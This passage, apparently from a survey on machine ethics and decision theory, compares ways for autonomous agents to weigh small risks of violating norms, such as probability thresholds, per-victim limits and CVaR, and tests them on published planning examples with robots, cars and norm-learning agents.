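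*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies slack to each action separately, keeping every action that scores within ε of the best one in that state, so the extra risk can add up over many actions. A robot that accepts an extra risk of one in a million at each of 100 steps may end up with a total risk 100 in a million above that of the safest policy.

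### Acceptable risks that add up

Two actions can each stay under a cap on the probability of violation while the pair exceeds it. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, turned this into a standard objection with a case about skiers. (Michael Smith is a different philosopher from Martin Smith, who devised the example of the three medications.)

In Tarsney's version, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless someone with a rifle shoots him first. The shooter's moral theory requires her to kill a deliberate attacker in defence of others, and absolutely forbids her to kill an innocent person. She cannot tell whether the skiers know they will set off an avalanche. Suppose she may ignore a chance of up to 5 per cent that she will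 kill an innocent person, and each skier, independently, has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. She ought to shoot each skier when the two are considered separately, but the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84 per cent, so she must not shoot both.

Some actions are acceptable separately but not together. In Huemer's example, a technician can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but it explodes if she cuts both. Cutting one wire therefore makes it wrong to cut the other. The skier case is different because each shot has the same effects whether or not the shooter fires the other.

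The reverse problem arises when a goal has priority. Suppose producing a masterpiece has strict priority over relieving poverty, and two artists need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the threshold, so each gift considered on its own is a mistake, because the money should go to the poor. But giving $20,000 to the pair is obligatory, because the chance that at least one of them produces a masterpiece is above the threshold.

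Repetition makes the problem worse. A car that accepts a 0.00001 risk of killing someone each time it passes a parked lorry stays far below any plausible limit for a single manoeuvre. If it passes 100,000 lorries and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one death is about 63 per cent.

The obvious repair is to apply the limit to the whole sequence, as a risk budget does for a single task, but Huemer replies that no such limit works for a long enough sequence. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below a thousandth of that, or 0.005 per cent. This standard is far stricter than any real court's. Yet if every case came close to that figure, the total risk would pass 5 per cent by the 1,026th conviction, and the courts would have to close.

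It is also unclear whose actions belong to the sequence. If other people's actions count, every conviction anywhere raises the standard of proof for the next jury. If they don't, a juror with no previous cases needs 95 per cent confidence, while one who has already helped convict a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence needs 99 per cent. Similarly, under a lifetime limit of 5 per cent, a car that takes the 0.00001 risk on each manoeuvre must stop after about 5,100 of them, although a new car of the same model could still pass the same lorry.

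This damages a moral theory more than a safety standard. A regulator can set a limit per trip or per million miles and admit that the choice of unit is a convention, but cannot then claim that risking a death becomes wrong at that limit.

### Splitting a risk until it disappears

If an agent ignores every outcome whose probability is below a threshold, it can ignore a total risk well above that threshold. Suppose an action has a 0.001 chance of killing someone, and this could happen in twenty equally likely ways, each with a probability of 0.00005. With a threshold of 0.0001, the agent ignores all twenty and treats the action as safe, although the total risk is ten times the threshold. A cap on the total probability the agent can ignore avoids this problem.

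Describing its situation correctly may not be enough for the agent to avoid this. Barrington gives the example of two military commanders who both describe the facts correctly. They want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.004 chance of going astray, and the threshold is 0.003. If Boris's missile goes astray, it will hit a building with 100 civilians in it, so he must not fire. If Doris's does, it is equally likely to hit a building with 99 civilians in it or one with 101. Each of those outcomes has a probability of 0.002, so she ignores both and may fire.

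Describing outcomes as finely as possible makes the problem worse, because every outcome can then fall below the threshold. Smith imagines an agent deciding whether to give a friend one pill from a pile of 10 million, of which ten are poisoned and the rest are painkillers. If each pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in 10 million. With a threshold of one in five million, the agent ignores all of them and has no outcomes left to average. Planning programs could easily run into this problem, because a long task can unfold in so many ways that nearly all of them fall below any threshold a designer would choose.

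Lee-Stronach's remedy is to compare each outcome's probability with that of the most probable outcome and ignore it only if the ratio is small, so the most probable outcome always counts. But Barrington shows that splitting the harmless outcomes can still change the verdict. Suppose an action is safe with probability 0.998 and breaks the norm with probability 0.002, and the agent ignores any outcome less than 0.003 times as likely as the most probable one. The agent then ignores the violation and may act. If the designer divides the safe outcome into two equally likely ones, for example by whether it rains, the ratio doubles to about 0.004, so the violation counts and the agent must not act.

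### Either side of the limit

With a threshold, a tiny difference in probability can change whether an act is permitted. Tarsney asks how it could be entirely acceptable to go to a ball game when the chance of breaking a promise is 0.27, yet strictly forbidden when it is 0.28. Similarly, the car that passes the school party ignores a probability just below its threshold of 0.001 but counts one just above it, and its estimate is unlikely to be accurate enough to tell which side the true probability is on.

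Any particular threshold is also hard to justify. Some risk managers base it on the background risks that people already run. For example, they would compare the worst effect of a new food additive with the everyday risk of similar harm. Smith reports the standard objection that background risks vary by time and place, and that people don't always ignore them. Smith instead suggests working backwards from preferences that seem rational, such as being willing to drive to the pharmacy. This keeps the theory consistent with those preferences, but it doesn't help a designer who is unsure how much risk a robot should take.

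Lee-Stronach lets the threshold vary with the moral stakes and the time available. If the threshold is inversely proportional to severity, the agent takes a risk into account whenever probability times severity exceeds a fixed number. For an action with only one possible violation, this test is the same as Barrington's limit on expected violation cost.

An agent that ignores risks below a threshold does not distinguish between them, even when one is much larger than another. In another of Barrington's cases, a clinician may ignore risks under 1 in 500,000. An ordinary vaccine dose has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. Adding a certain chemical turns the dose pink and raises that risk a hundredfold, to 1 in a million. Both risks are below the threshold, so the clinician has no reason to prefer the ordinary dose.

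Setting the threshold between the two risks would fix this case, but the threshold would have to move again if a blue vaccine arrived that was ten times as safe as the ordinary one. To separate the two vaccines, it would need to fall below the ordinary dose's risk of death, so that risk would start to count. If deaths have strict priority, giving no vaccine would then rank above giving the ordinary dose, which was the best option before the blue vaccine arrived.

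Treating a small probability as zero also distorts unrelated decisions. Suppose a man has promised not to play the trumpet when his housemate is at home. The chance that the housemate is in tonight is 1 in 365, and the man may ignore any chance below 1 in 350. If a billionaire offers him a bet that wins him a billion dollars if the housemate is in and loses him one cent if not, he must refuse, because he has set the chance of winning to zero. For the same reason, a robot that ignores the chance that someone is standing behind a door would not spend even a second checking.

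Filtered Maximization avoids these faults, since small risks still count when the agent chooses among the actions that pass the filter. But it has the skier problem, because two errands with expected violation costs of 600 are each within a limit of 1,000 but together exceed it. Barrington also leaves open what the agent should do when no action passes.

The method can also make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose an agent plans to kill one person, for a very large benefit, if a 1 in 20,000 event occurs. The plan's expected violation cost is 500, so it passes. If the event occurs, the killing has a violation cost of 10 million, and the agent must refuse to carry out the plan. Barrington accepts that the method violates independence, the axiom of decision theory that excludes such reversals.

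### A limit for each victim

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply to the skier case by applying the limit to each potential victim. If a norm against killing exists to protect individuals, the relevant risk is each individual's. Each skier has a 4 per cent chance of being wrongly killed, and this doesn't rise when the shooter also fires at the other skier, so she may shoot both. Similarly, a car may pass 100,000 lorries, each at a risk of 0.00001, if each pass endangers different people.

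The conflict returns when the same person bears both risks. Two independent 4 per cent chances of wronging one neighbour still come to 7.84 per cent. Huemer grants that such cases are rarer, and presses a different objection. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and a soldier has three ways to end a just war, all of which would save far more lives than they cost:

- shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian;
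- bomb a building with 500 people in it, who are either all civilians (10 per cent) or all combatants (90 per cent);
- let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians.

The first option puts one person 0.1 percentage points over the limit, so the rule forbids it. The third is certain to kill a million innocent people, but each resident of the ten cities has only a 10 per cent chance of dying, so the rule permits it.

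The objection is decisive against using this limit alone, because an operator could satisfy the limit by rotating delivery routes until no resident bore much risk, without preventing any deaths. But a limit on each person's risk protects the neighbour whom a robot endangers every day, which criteria based only on total violation cost cannot do. A designer could add a limit on expected deaths, which would rule out destroying the city.

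### Deriving the limit from something else

Some philosophers try to derive a threshold instead of choosing one. Lazar and Lee-Stronach put an upper bound on the total value of lesser goods, as with the bounded costs for headaches. In Barrington's illustration, a bound of 1,000 and a violation cost of 10 million give a probability limit of 1 in 10,000. This approach avoids a sudden jump at the limit and doesn't require ignoring any probabilities, but the designer still sets the limit by choosing the bound.

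The method runs into trouble when there are several ranks of norms. Suppose saving lives ranks below not killing but above money. The first life saved is worth a million units, each further life is worth less than the one before, and the total is always below 5 million. The president of a charity will save 5 million lives by going to work today. Driving one of his cars there would save one more life, by removing carbon from the air, but costs a dollar more than driving another. After the first life, the other 4,999,999 are worth less than 4 million units together, or under 0.8 each on average, so the extra life is worth less than 0.8. If a dollar is worth one unit, the method implies that he should keep the dollar, even though saving lives ranks above money.

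Tarsney's derivation uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for each level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely to. It is hard to see why anyone would choose a dominated option, whatever their attitude to risk.

Suppose a man may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house, but would rather go to the game. If he made no promise, painting is worth 5 and the game 20. If he did promise, keeping the promise is better than any ordinary good and breaking it is worse than any ordinary loss. Let p be the probability that he promised. Painting has probability p of being worth at least 20, since that happens only if he keeps a promise. The game has probability 1 − p of being worth at least 20, since that happens only if there was no promise. Painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any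 of the other possible values, so it dominates when p ≥ 1 − p, a threshold of 0.5. If his team also has a one-in-three chance of losing, which would spoil the game for him, the condition becomes p ≥ ⅔(1 − p), and the threshold falls to 0.4.

Such a threshold is far too high for serious norms. It would allow a judge to sentence a defendant who had a 49 per cent chance of being innocent, and it is the same for white lies as for killing. Tarsney regards it as a minimum requirement that other principles could make stricter.

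The derivation also depends on treating compliance as supremely valuable. If keeping the promise were worth only 5, painting would never reach 20 and so would not dominate the game at any p below 1. Few people would regard a car's failure to hit a pedestrian as an achievement greater than any ordinary good. Tarsney points out that with enough background uncertainty about the options' value, the argument works without this assumption, and the threshold can come arbitrarily close to zero. But the designer then has to quantify that uncertainty.

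In the skier case, Tarsney proposes that an absolute norm applies to each choice separately. The shooter makes two choices, each acceptable, and the pair does not have to pass a further test. This holds even if she can hit both skiers with one bullet, provided she could also have shot them separately. If a single bullet through both is her only way to save anyone, she has one choice with a 7.84 per cent risk, and she must let twenty people die. Tarsney concedes that this result is very counterintuitive but argues that every alternative is worse.

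A chain of cases supports that claim. Suppose someone may press a button that saves ten people but has a 0.01 chance of killing an innocent person. A thousand different people may then each press such a button, and it seems that one person may press a thousand of them, although the chance of at least one wrongful death is then about 99.996 per cent. She could presumably press them all at once, or press one master button with the same effect. If she may also press the master button when there are no separate buttons, it is hard to forbid killing ten innocent people for certain to save 10,000. Tarsney would reject the step that turns a thousand choices into one.

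That answer works poorly for machines. A program that computes a whole policy in advance makes one choice that covers every later step, while one that replans at each step makes thousands. The norm could forbid the first program and permit the second even if both drive in exactly the same way.

### Ignoring the abnormal

Smith concludes that improbability is the wrong test for deciding which risks to ignore. Most people would drive to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache. They would not get them by entering an innocent person in a lottery in which one ticket means death, even if there were so many tickets that the lottery was safer than the drive. Any probability threshold that lets them ignore the risk of the drive would also let them ignore the smaller risk of the lottery.

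Smith proposes instead that the agent ignore sufficiently abnormal outcomes, where an abnormal outcome is one that would need a special explanation. A death caused by the drive would need one, such as failed brakes or a driver who lost consciousness, but the fatal ticket coming up would not, because some ticket had to come up. Each outcome gets a whole-number degree of abnormality, with 0 for the most normal. The agent drops outcomes above a chosen degree and weights the rest by probability as usual.

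The degrees follow a different rule from probabilities:

abnormality of (X or Y) = the smaller of the abnormality of X and the abnormality of Y.

To explain why X or Y happened, you only need to explain whichever needs less explaining. When a risk is split, at least one part is therefore always as normal as the whole, so a designer can't make the risk disappear by splitting it. All 10 million pills have degree 0, so the agent can't ignore any of them. Finer descriptions can still change an action's score, but Smith proves that beyond a certain point further splitting has no effect.

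The same rule creates the theory's most serious problem. Suppose 20 supports hold up a damaged roof, which will fall if any one of them fails. Inspectors have tested each support carefully, so any failure would need an explanation. The collapse of the roof is then just as abnormal as the failure of one support, so under the theory a resident may ignore the risk of collapse. But if each support has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, the roof has an 18 per cent chance of falling. Smith leaves this unsolved, apart from noting that the designer could set a stricter threshold. An autonomous vehicle with thousands of well-tested components raises much the same problem.

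Random risks cause the opposite problem. On Smith's theory, an agent must not give someone a pill to cure a headache even if only one in a billion such pills is poisoned. Many robots represent sensor error as a random draw, and an error of that kind arguably needs no more explanation than the result of a lottery. If so, the car whose sensors give a 3 in 10⁸⁹ chance of a pedestrian in its path can't ignore that chance, and strict priority again stops it from moving.

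Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers three other objections from Lundgren and Stefánsson. In one, two actions have the same results in all normal circumstances, but the second is worse in one abnormal circumstance. An agent that ignores the abnormal circumstance is indifferent between them, although the second has no advantage. Smith replies that the agent can break ties by comparing expected costs across all possibilities. This works only for exact ties. If the second action is a penny cheaper in all normal circumstances, the agent prefers it, however bad the abnormal result.

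Their second objection is that the theory lets people ignore dangers that they could easily manage, such as a treatable illness without early symptoms. Smith answers that how abnormal a possibility is depends on the evidence. Lyme disease would need much less explanation after a tick bite, but without any such sign a traveller can reasonably ignore it when booking a holiday. However, the objection is strongest when an easy precaution is available, and booking a holiday is not a decision about whether to take one.

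Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that nobody should ignore extreme dangers, such as high levels of the radioactive gas radon in building materials. Smith replies that a high level would be abnormal if the particular materials had tested clean, but not merely because the average level is low. Smith accepts, however, that an agent may sometimes ignore even a risk of catastrophe. For example, one route to the shops might pass some embassies and so carry a minutely higher chance of a collision with an envoy whose absence from peace talks leads to nuclear war. A shopper who took this risk seriously would choose a shop to avoid it, regardless of distance and prices.

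Smith's theory permits either ignoring abnormal outcomes or counting them. A person can leave that choice open, but a designer has to decide which the program will do.

### Which limits an agent could compute

The limit on expected violation cost is the easiest to implement for a whole task, because expected costs add up over steps. A planner can treat the task as an ordinary constrained Markov decision process. A cap on the probability of violation is harder to implement, but designers can enforce it with a risk budget. Lazar and Lee-Stronach's bounded values require the agent to keep a running total, as with CVaR, because the value of one more minor benefit depends on how many came before.

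Planners can also compute slack. *Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (2017) cites a result by Pineda and colleagues that turns a constrained problem into a series of lexicographic problems with slack, so a good algorithm for slack would also handle limits on expected cost. Learning by trial and error is less reliable. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers agents that gain nothing from improving a higher-priority objective once it passes a threshold. Bellman's equation does not hold for these agents, and Q-learning, the standard learning method, is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy.

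A limit on the risk to each victim requires more information than most robots have. The agent must recognise the same person on different days and record the risk it has imposed on them, which may itself break privacy norms. Checking stochastic dominance only requires comparing two distributions level by level, but it often leaves several options, so the agent needs another criterion to choose among them.

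Once the degrees of abnormality are assigned, applying Smith's rule involves little more than taking minimums and averaging what is left. The degrees are hard to obtain because accident records give frequencies, and on Smith's account a low frequency alone does not make an outcome abnormal. Engineers would have to judge how much explanation each kind of failure would need.

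## Planning models that score uncertain violations

Several researchers have designed planners that compute an agent's action from its norms, the costs of violating them and the agent's uncertainty. Each planner uses one criterion to score uncertain violations. The published examples are small enough to rescore by hand under other criteria, and in some of them a different criterion would have changed the agent's action.

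### Suspending a norm at a price

The vacuum-cleaning robot that Kasenberg and Scheutz described in 2018 minimises expected cost. The planner they built on looks for the policy most likely to satisfy every requirement, but that goal cannot help their robot choose, because every policy has zero chance of full compliance. A person in the building makes a new mess with probability 0.2 at each time step, and the robot must sometimes stop to recharge, so the rooms cannot stay clean forever.

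Kasenberg and Scheutz break the tie by letting the robot suspend norms. At each step, the robot chooses a physical action and decides which norms to suspend. A small program tracks compliance with each norm. When the robot suspends a norm, the program skips that step and the robot receives a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The weights are 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not talking to someone who is speaking, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not injuring people or letting them be injured. Each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before.

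A robot with only the cleaning norm suspends the norm briefly to recharge, because a flat battery would mean suspending it permanently. If the robot finds a puddle that would damage it, it can wait three steps for the water to evaporate, at a cost of 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701. Damaging itself would have a cost of 200, so the robot waits and cleans the other room in the meantime.

Broken glass is a harder case because it injures the person if they walk into the room. The person changes rooms with probability 0.125 at each step, so ignoring the glass for even one step has an expected cost of at least 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. The robot therefore vacuums up the glass, which damages the robot but has a cost of only 200.

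Kasenberg and Scheutz calculate only these expected costs. The table shows how the other criteria, applied to their weights, decide between vacuuming at once and leaving the glass for one step. The switch point is the chance of injury at which the robot switches from leaving the glass to vacuuming at once.

| Criterion | Score for leaving the glass | Score for vacuuming | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|
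| Worst case | 40,001 | 200 | 0 |
| CVaR, level 0.95 | 40,001 | 200 | 0.00025 |
| Expected cost | 5,001 | 200 | 0.005 |
| Threshold, ε = 0.001 | 5,001 | 200 | 0.005 |
| VaR, level 0.95 | 40,001 | 200 | 0.05 |

The robot vacuums under all five criteria, so the example gives no reason to prefer one of them. The choice would depend on the criterion if the person rarely moved. If the chance of injury were 0.001, leaving the glass would have an expected cost of 41 but a CVaR of 801, so the robot would damage itself under CVaR but not under expected cost.

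Misjudging how long a hazard lasts can be a bigger mistake than choosing the wrong criterion. The switch point of about 0.5 per cent for expected cost assumes that the danger lasts one step, perhaps because someone is about to sweep up the glass. If the glass stays and the chance of injury is p at every step, ignoring the glass forever has an expected cost of (1 + 40,000p) / (1 − 0.99), which is below 200 only if p is less than one in 40,000. Making the danger permanent therefore lowers the switch point by a factor of about 200, whereas replacing expected cost with CVaR at level 0.95 lowers it by a factor of 20.

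### Discounting later violations

In another version of the example, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone, about the glass. The robot needs one step to reach them, and the probability that they will still be talking is 0.8, so the expected cost of interrupting is 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. After the warning, the robot leaves the glass on the floor for good. One unit of dirt per step adds 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, for a total of 103.96. This is less than 200, so the robot warns the person and never cleans up.

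That choice depends on the discount factor. At 0.995 instead of 0.99, the permanent mess alone would have a discounted cost of 200, and the robot would do better to vacuum. A small change in a technical setting can therefore decide whether the robot clears up broken glass, which most people would not expect.

Discounting also rewards delay for its own sake. Once the person is safe, putting off the vacuuming by one step adds a penalty of 1 for the dirty floor but lowers the penalty for the damage by 2. The same is true at every later step, so the robot never vacuums. The effect is more disturbing for injuries. Postponing an injury that is certain to happen by one step lowers the penalty by 400, so the robot would damage itself just to delay the injury slightly.

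Kasenberg and Scheutz discuss two alternatives and find fault with both. The robot could plan only up to a fixed time, but then it would ignore everything afterwards. It could minimise its average cost per step over an endless future, but then any violation that eventually stops, even an injury, would average out to zero. They suggest that some mixture may work better. The problem is less serious for an agent with short, separate tasks, such as a delivery robot, which can add up the costs of each task without discounting.

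### Planning for the worst the agent believes possible

Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) treat each situation as either compatible with the agent's beliefs or not, without assigning probabilities. For each action, the planner adds up the weights of the norms it would break in each compatible situation and takes the highest total. In their emergency vehicle example, the car stays put, with a total of 1, because moving right would have a total of 2 if a cyclist is there.

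Their objection to averaging, that the possibilities may not be equally likely, does not apply to a car whose sensors supply probabilities. Such a car should move right when the chance of a cyclist is below 0.5 under expected cost, or below 0.025 under CVaR at level 0.95. Under the worst-case rule, the car stays where it is however small that chance is. It would stay whether the norm protecting the cyclist had a weight of 1.01 or a million, because only the order of the two scores matters.

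*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) takes a middle course for agents that cannot observe their current state but can assign a probability to each possible state. At each step, the planner scores an action by its average cost over the worst share of those states. Unlike a chance constraint, this does not require the designer to classify states as safe or dangerous. With a 5 per cent chance of a cyclist and a level of 0.9, moving right scores 1, the same as staying.

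The method can still be severe over a long task because the planner adds up the scores of the individual steps. If the cleaning robot with ten doorways could not see whether it was about to get in someone's way, the method would be as severe as nested CVaR.

If there is no cyclist, the facts favour moving right while the car's beliefs favour staying. To close this gap, Engesser and Ciabattoni rewrite both norms in terms of the car's beliefs:

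- Move right if you believe that an emergency vehicle is coming and you can rule out a cyclist.
- Do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist.

Both now have a weight of 1. If the car cannot rule out a cyclist, moving right breaks the rule against doing so, and staying breaks neither norm. This is true whether or not a cyclist is there, so an observer who knows all the facts reaches the same verdict as the car. The two norms can no longer conflict, so their relative weights stop mattering too.

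Rewriting the norms also makes planning easier, because the planner no longer has to search through possible situations. It can instead use an existing type of solver to find the set of conditions it can break for the lowest total penalty.

But the rewriting closes the gap partly by changing what counts as a violation. A car that holds up an ambulance beside an empty cycle lane breaks a norm of weight 1 under the original norms but none under the new ones, so its record would not show that its caution delayed the ambulance. The opposite error is worse. If the car wrongly rules out a cyclist, it can move right and hit one without breaking either new norm. Engesser and Ciabattoni's proof that the gap closes avoids this case by assuming that the car's beliefs are correct. A designer would need a further norm that requires the car to check for cyclists. The logic could express this as a duty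 to look, though it cannot express a duty to hold a particular belief.

### A criterion and a tolerance for each rule

A designer need not use the same criterion for every norm. In Wongpiromsarn's extension of rulebooks, each rule has its own risk criterion and its own tolerance. The planner scores an action on each rule and records only the excess:

excess = max(score − tolerance, 0)

It then compares the excesses in order of priority. Two actions within the tolerance for collisions tie on that rule, so the comparison moves to the lane-keeping rule.

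In the worked example, the car approaches pedestrians on the pavement at 15 metres per second. It can keep its speed, slow gently, brake to a stop, or keep its speed and move over by one metre. The rulebook ranks avoiding a collision first and keeping to the lane second. Traffic flow and passenger comfort rank below both, but not against each other.

| Option | Chance that someone steps out | Collision cost if they do | Lane cost | Flow cost | Comfort cost |
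|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Emergency stop | 2% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Move over | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lane cost is the deviation in metres, and the flow cost is how far the car's speed drops below the limit. The comfort cost is the square of any braking beyond a comfortable rate. Emergency braking makes people most likely to step out, but the car stops before it reaches them.

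Keeping speed and slowing gently both carry some risk of a collision, and the criteria disagree about which is riskier.

| Criterion | Keep speed | Slow gently |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| CVaR, level 0.95 | 4.5 | 35 |
| CVaR, level 0.99 | 22.5 | 175 |
| CVaR, level 0.999 | 225 | 175 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |

CVaR favors slowing gently only when the share of outcomes it averages is below 0.225 / 175, or about 0.0013. That is roughly the worst one in 780 outcomes, which corresponds to a level of about 0.9987. At the usual levels from finance, CVaR ranks the two options as expected cost does, so an engineer who replaced expected cost with CVaR at level 0.95 to make the car more careful would get the same ranking.

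### How tolerances change the choice

The tolerances matter more than the criterion here. With zero tolerance for collisions, expected cost, CVaR and the worst case all rule out keeping speed and slowing gently, which leaves the emergency stop and moving over. Lane-keeping ranks above flow and comfort, so the car makes an emergency stop whenever it meets people like these on the pavement, neglecting the lower norms as critics of strict priority predict.

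The next table shows the best option for different tolerances, with the tolerances for flow and comfort set to zero. Wongpiromsarn works through some of these combinations, and the rest follow from the same costs.

| Criterion for collisions | Tolerance for collisions | Best option, lane tolerance below 1 m | Best option, lane tolerance 1 m or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | Below 0.225 | Emergency stop | Move over |
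| Expected cost | 0.225 or more | Keep speed | Keep speed or move over |
| Worst case | Below 175 | Emergency stop | Move over |
| Worst case | From 175 to below 225 | Slow gently | Move over |
| Worst case | 225 or more | Keep speed | Keep speed or move over |
| VaR, level 0.999 | 0 | Keep speed | Keep speed or move over |

Many drivers would probably slow gently, but that option wins in only one cell of the table. A designer who chose it on worst-case grounds would have to tolerate hitting someone at 13.2 metres per second (48 km/h) but not at 15 (54 km/h), which would be hard to defend. The VaR rule amounts to a chance constraint that allows a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision. Keeping speed carries exactly that risk, so under any stricter limit the car would make an emergency stop instead of driving past at full speed.

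These tolerances avoid some of the problems with slack. An option's excess does not depend on what else is available, so adding a third route cannot reverse the ranking of the other two. If every option exceeds the tolerance, the car can still choose the one with the smallest excess.

However, the car has no reason to reduce a risk that is already within the tolerance. In the last column, it may be indifferent between passing at full speed, with a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting someone, and moving over by a metre, with no chance of hitting anyone. Barrington's clinician was indifferent between two vaccines for the same reason. A designer could add a low-priority rule that counts any remaining risk of a collision, to break such ties in favour of the safer option.

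Wongpiromsarn also proves that if a rejected option does better than the chosen one on some rule, the chosen option must do better on another rule that is not lower in priority, in circumstances that have some chance of occurring. This should help inspectors, and it means that a passenger who complains about an emergency stop can be told which rule and circumstances led to it.

### Searching a continuous range of policies

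A table is enough to compare four options, but a real car can brake and steer in endless combinations. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) describes a way to search them. The planner divides the range of policies into boxes and measures the risk of the policy at the centre of each box. It assumes a known limit on how quickly risk can change between similar policies, so it can use that measurement to calculate the highest and lowest possible risk for every policy in the box.

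Starting with the most important rule, the planner discards boxes that cannot contain a best policy and splits the rest into smaller boxes. It need not solve one rule exactly before moving on to the next. If it runs out of time, it returns the best policy it has found and, for each rule, a guaranteed limit on how much lower the excess could be under any policy still being considered. Wongpiromsarn tried the method on a simulated motorway merge in which the rules on collisions, rear braking, headway and comfort all used CVaR.

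The guarantee assumes the planner can measure each policy's risk exactly. In practice it would often have to estimate the risk from simulated drives, which can easily miss rare collisions.

### Comparing plans under several moral theories

The rulebook designer has to decide which norms matter most, but people may disagree about that. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) lets a planner use several moral theories at once. Stakeholders can rank the theories or give them equal rank.

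Their method builds on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea that a good decision is one the agent could defend however things turned out. The planner checks every possible outcome of every plan for objections that could be raised in hindsight. An outcome is open to an objection if, according to some theory, another plan could have led to a better outcome and the agent could have expected that plan to do better. The planner multiplies each outcome's probability by the number of objections to it, adds up the results for each plan and picks the plan with the lowest total. If a company spends its money on a promising drug and the research fails, the failure alone doesn't justify an objection.

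With a single theory that compares expected costs, this procedure gives the same answer as minimising expected cost. The plan with the lowest expected cost faces no objections, because no other plan could have been expected to do better, and every plan with a higher expected cost faces at least one. In the lorry example, the switch point would stay at 0.0009. The two methods differ only when theories disagree.

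Kolker and colleagues test it on a well-known dilemma. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and will receive more in 200 minutes. He could take some from the house of his neighbour Carla, but she might die without it. In each ten-minute step, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying without insulin and Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying without hers. If Hal waits, his chance of surviving all 20 steps is about one in 90 million.

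| Ranking of the theories | What Hal does | Total of objections |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's life and Carla's life level | Steals the insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal's life first | Steals the insulin | 0 |
| Carla's life first | Waits | 0 |
| Both lives and an absolute ban on stealing, all level | Steals the insulin | 0.237 |

Giving one life strict priority leads the planner to neglect the other. If Carla's life comes first, Hal must accept almost certain death rather than put her at any risk, and if his own comes first, any chance of saving it justifies any risk to her. Both rankings also reduce the total of objections to zero, because the planner disregards objections from a lower-ranked theory when a higher-ranked one favours the chosen plan. A plan with a total of zero can therefore still be hard to defend to some of the people it affects.

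Under the absolute ban on stealing, any plan with a nonzero chance of theft is a violation. If the ban ranked above the other theories, Hal would have to wait. If it ranks level with them, it only adds objections, weighted by the probability of the outcomes in which Hal steals. This avoids paralysis, but the ban no longer works as an absolute norm. When Kolker and colleagues replaced it with a rule that allows taking the insulin in return for compensation, Hal left the largest sum he could. The total fell to 0.147, though they also ranked Carla's life below Hal's in that test.

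### Obeying norms that are probable enough

An agent learning local norms must decide how to treat those it is unsure about. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) place agents in a simulated orchard beside a river, where they collect apples and must keep the water clean. A newcomer starts by giving each of 68 candidate norms a probability of 5 per cent, then updates these probabilities as it watches three experienced agents. It ignores a norm until the probability reaches 95 per cent, and then obeys it.

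In principle, their agents should subtract the expected cost of violations from the value of what they gain. Calculating this exactly would mean averaging over every possible set of norms, and 68 candidate norms form about 3 × 10²⁰ sets, so the agents use the threshold as a shortcut.

The threshold's weakness is that it ignores how serious a breach would be. Suppose an apple is worth 1 and taking it against a norm costs 100. An agent that minimised expected cost would leave the apple once the norm's probability passed 1 per cent, but an agent with a 95 per cent threshold would still take it at 94 per cent. For grave norms, such a threshold is close to what Huemer calls full tolerance.

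The newcomer also accepts many norms that nobody follows. After 300 steps in tests with five real norms, it had found 83 per cent of them, but only 32 per cent of the norms it accepted were real. Some of the extra norms largely repeated others, such as duties to clean the river at slightly different levels of pollution. Others arose by accident. The agents always cleaned the river before it became very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone move while more than 55 per cent of it was polluted, and concluded that moving was then forbidden. If it obeyed this norm, it would stand still when the river most needed cleaning, so a false norm can stop an agent from acting even when no remote risk is involved.

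The newcomer made the opposite error with a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner, ignoring a real norm because it was hard to obey. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so the newcomer's confidence in the norm reached only about 40 per cent on average.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also try a method in which the agent picks a set of norms at random according to their probabilities, follows it for a while and then picks again. If a norm has a probability of 40 per cent, the agent obeys it about 40 per cent of the time. This helps agents explore, but they often dropped a long task halfway because the next set did not include the duty that required it. When new agents gradually replaced old ones, the population lost all its original duties but kept some prohibitions.

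### Small examples and chosen numbers

The researchers chose nearly all the weights and probabilities in these examples, and modest changes can reverse a result. In the pedestrian example, the emergency stop is harmless because a car braking at 4.5 metres per second squared from 15 metres per second stops in exactly 25 metres, the distance to the pedestrians. If the brakes respond a tenth of a second late, the car is still moving at 3.7 metres per second when it reaches them. The collision cost is then only 13.5, but the chance that someone steps out is 2 per cent, so the expected cost is 0.27, which is worse than the 0.225 for keeping speed.

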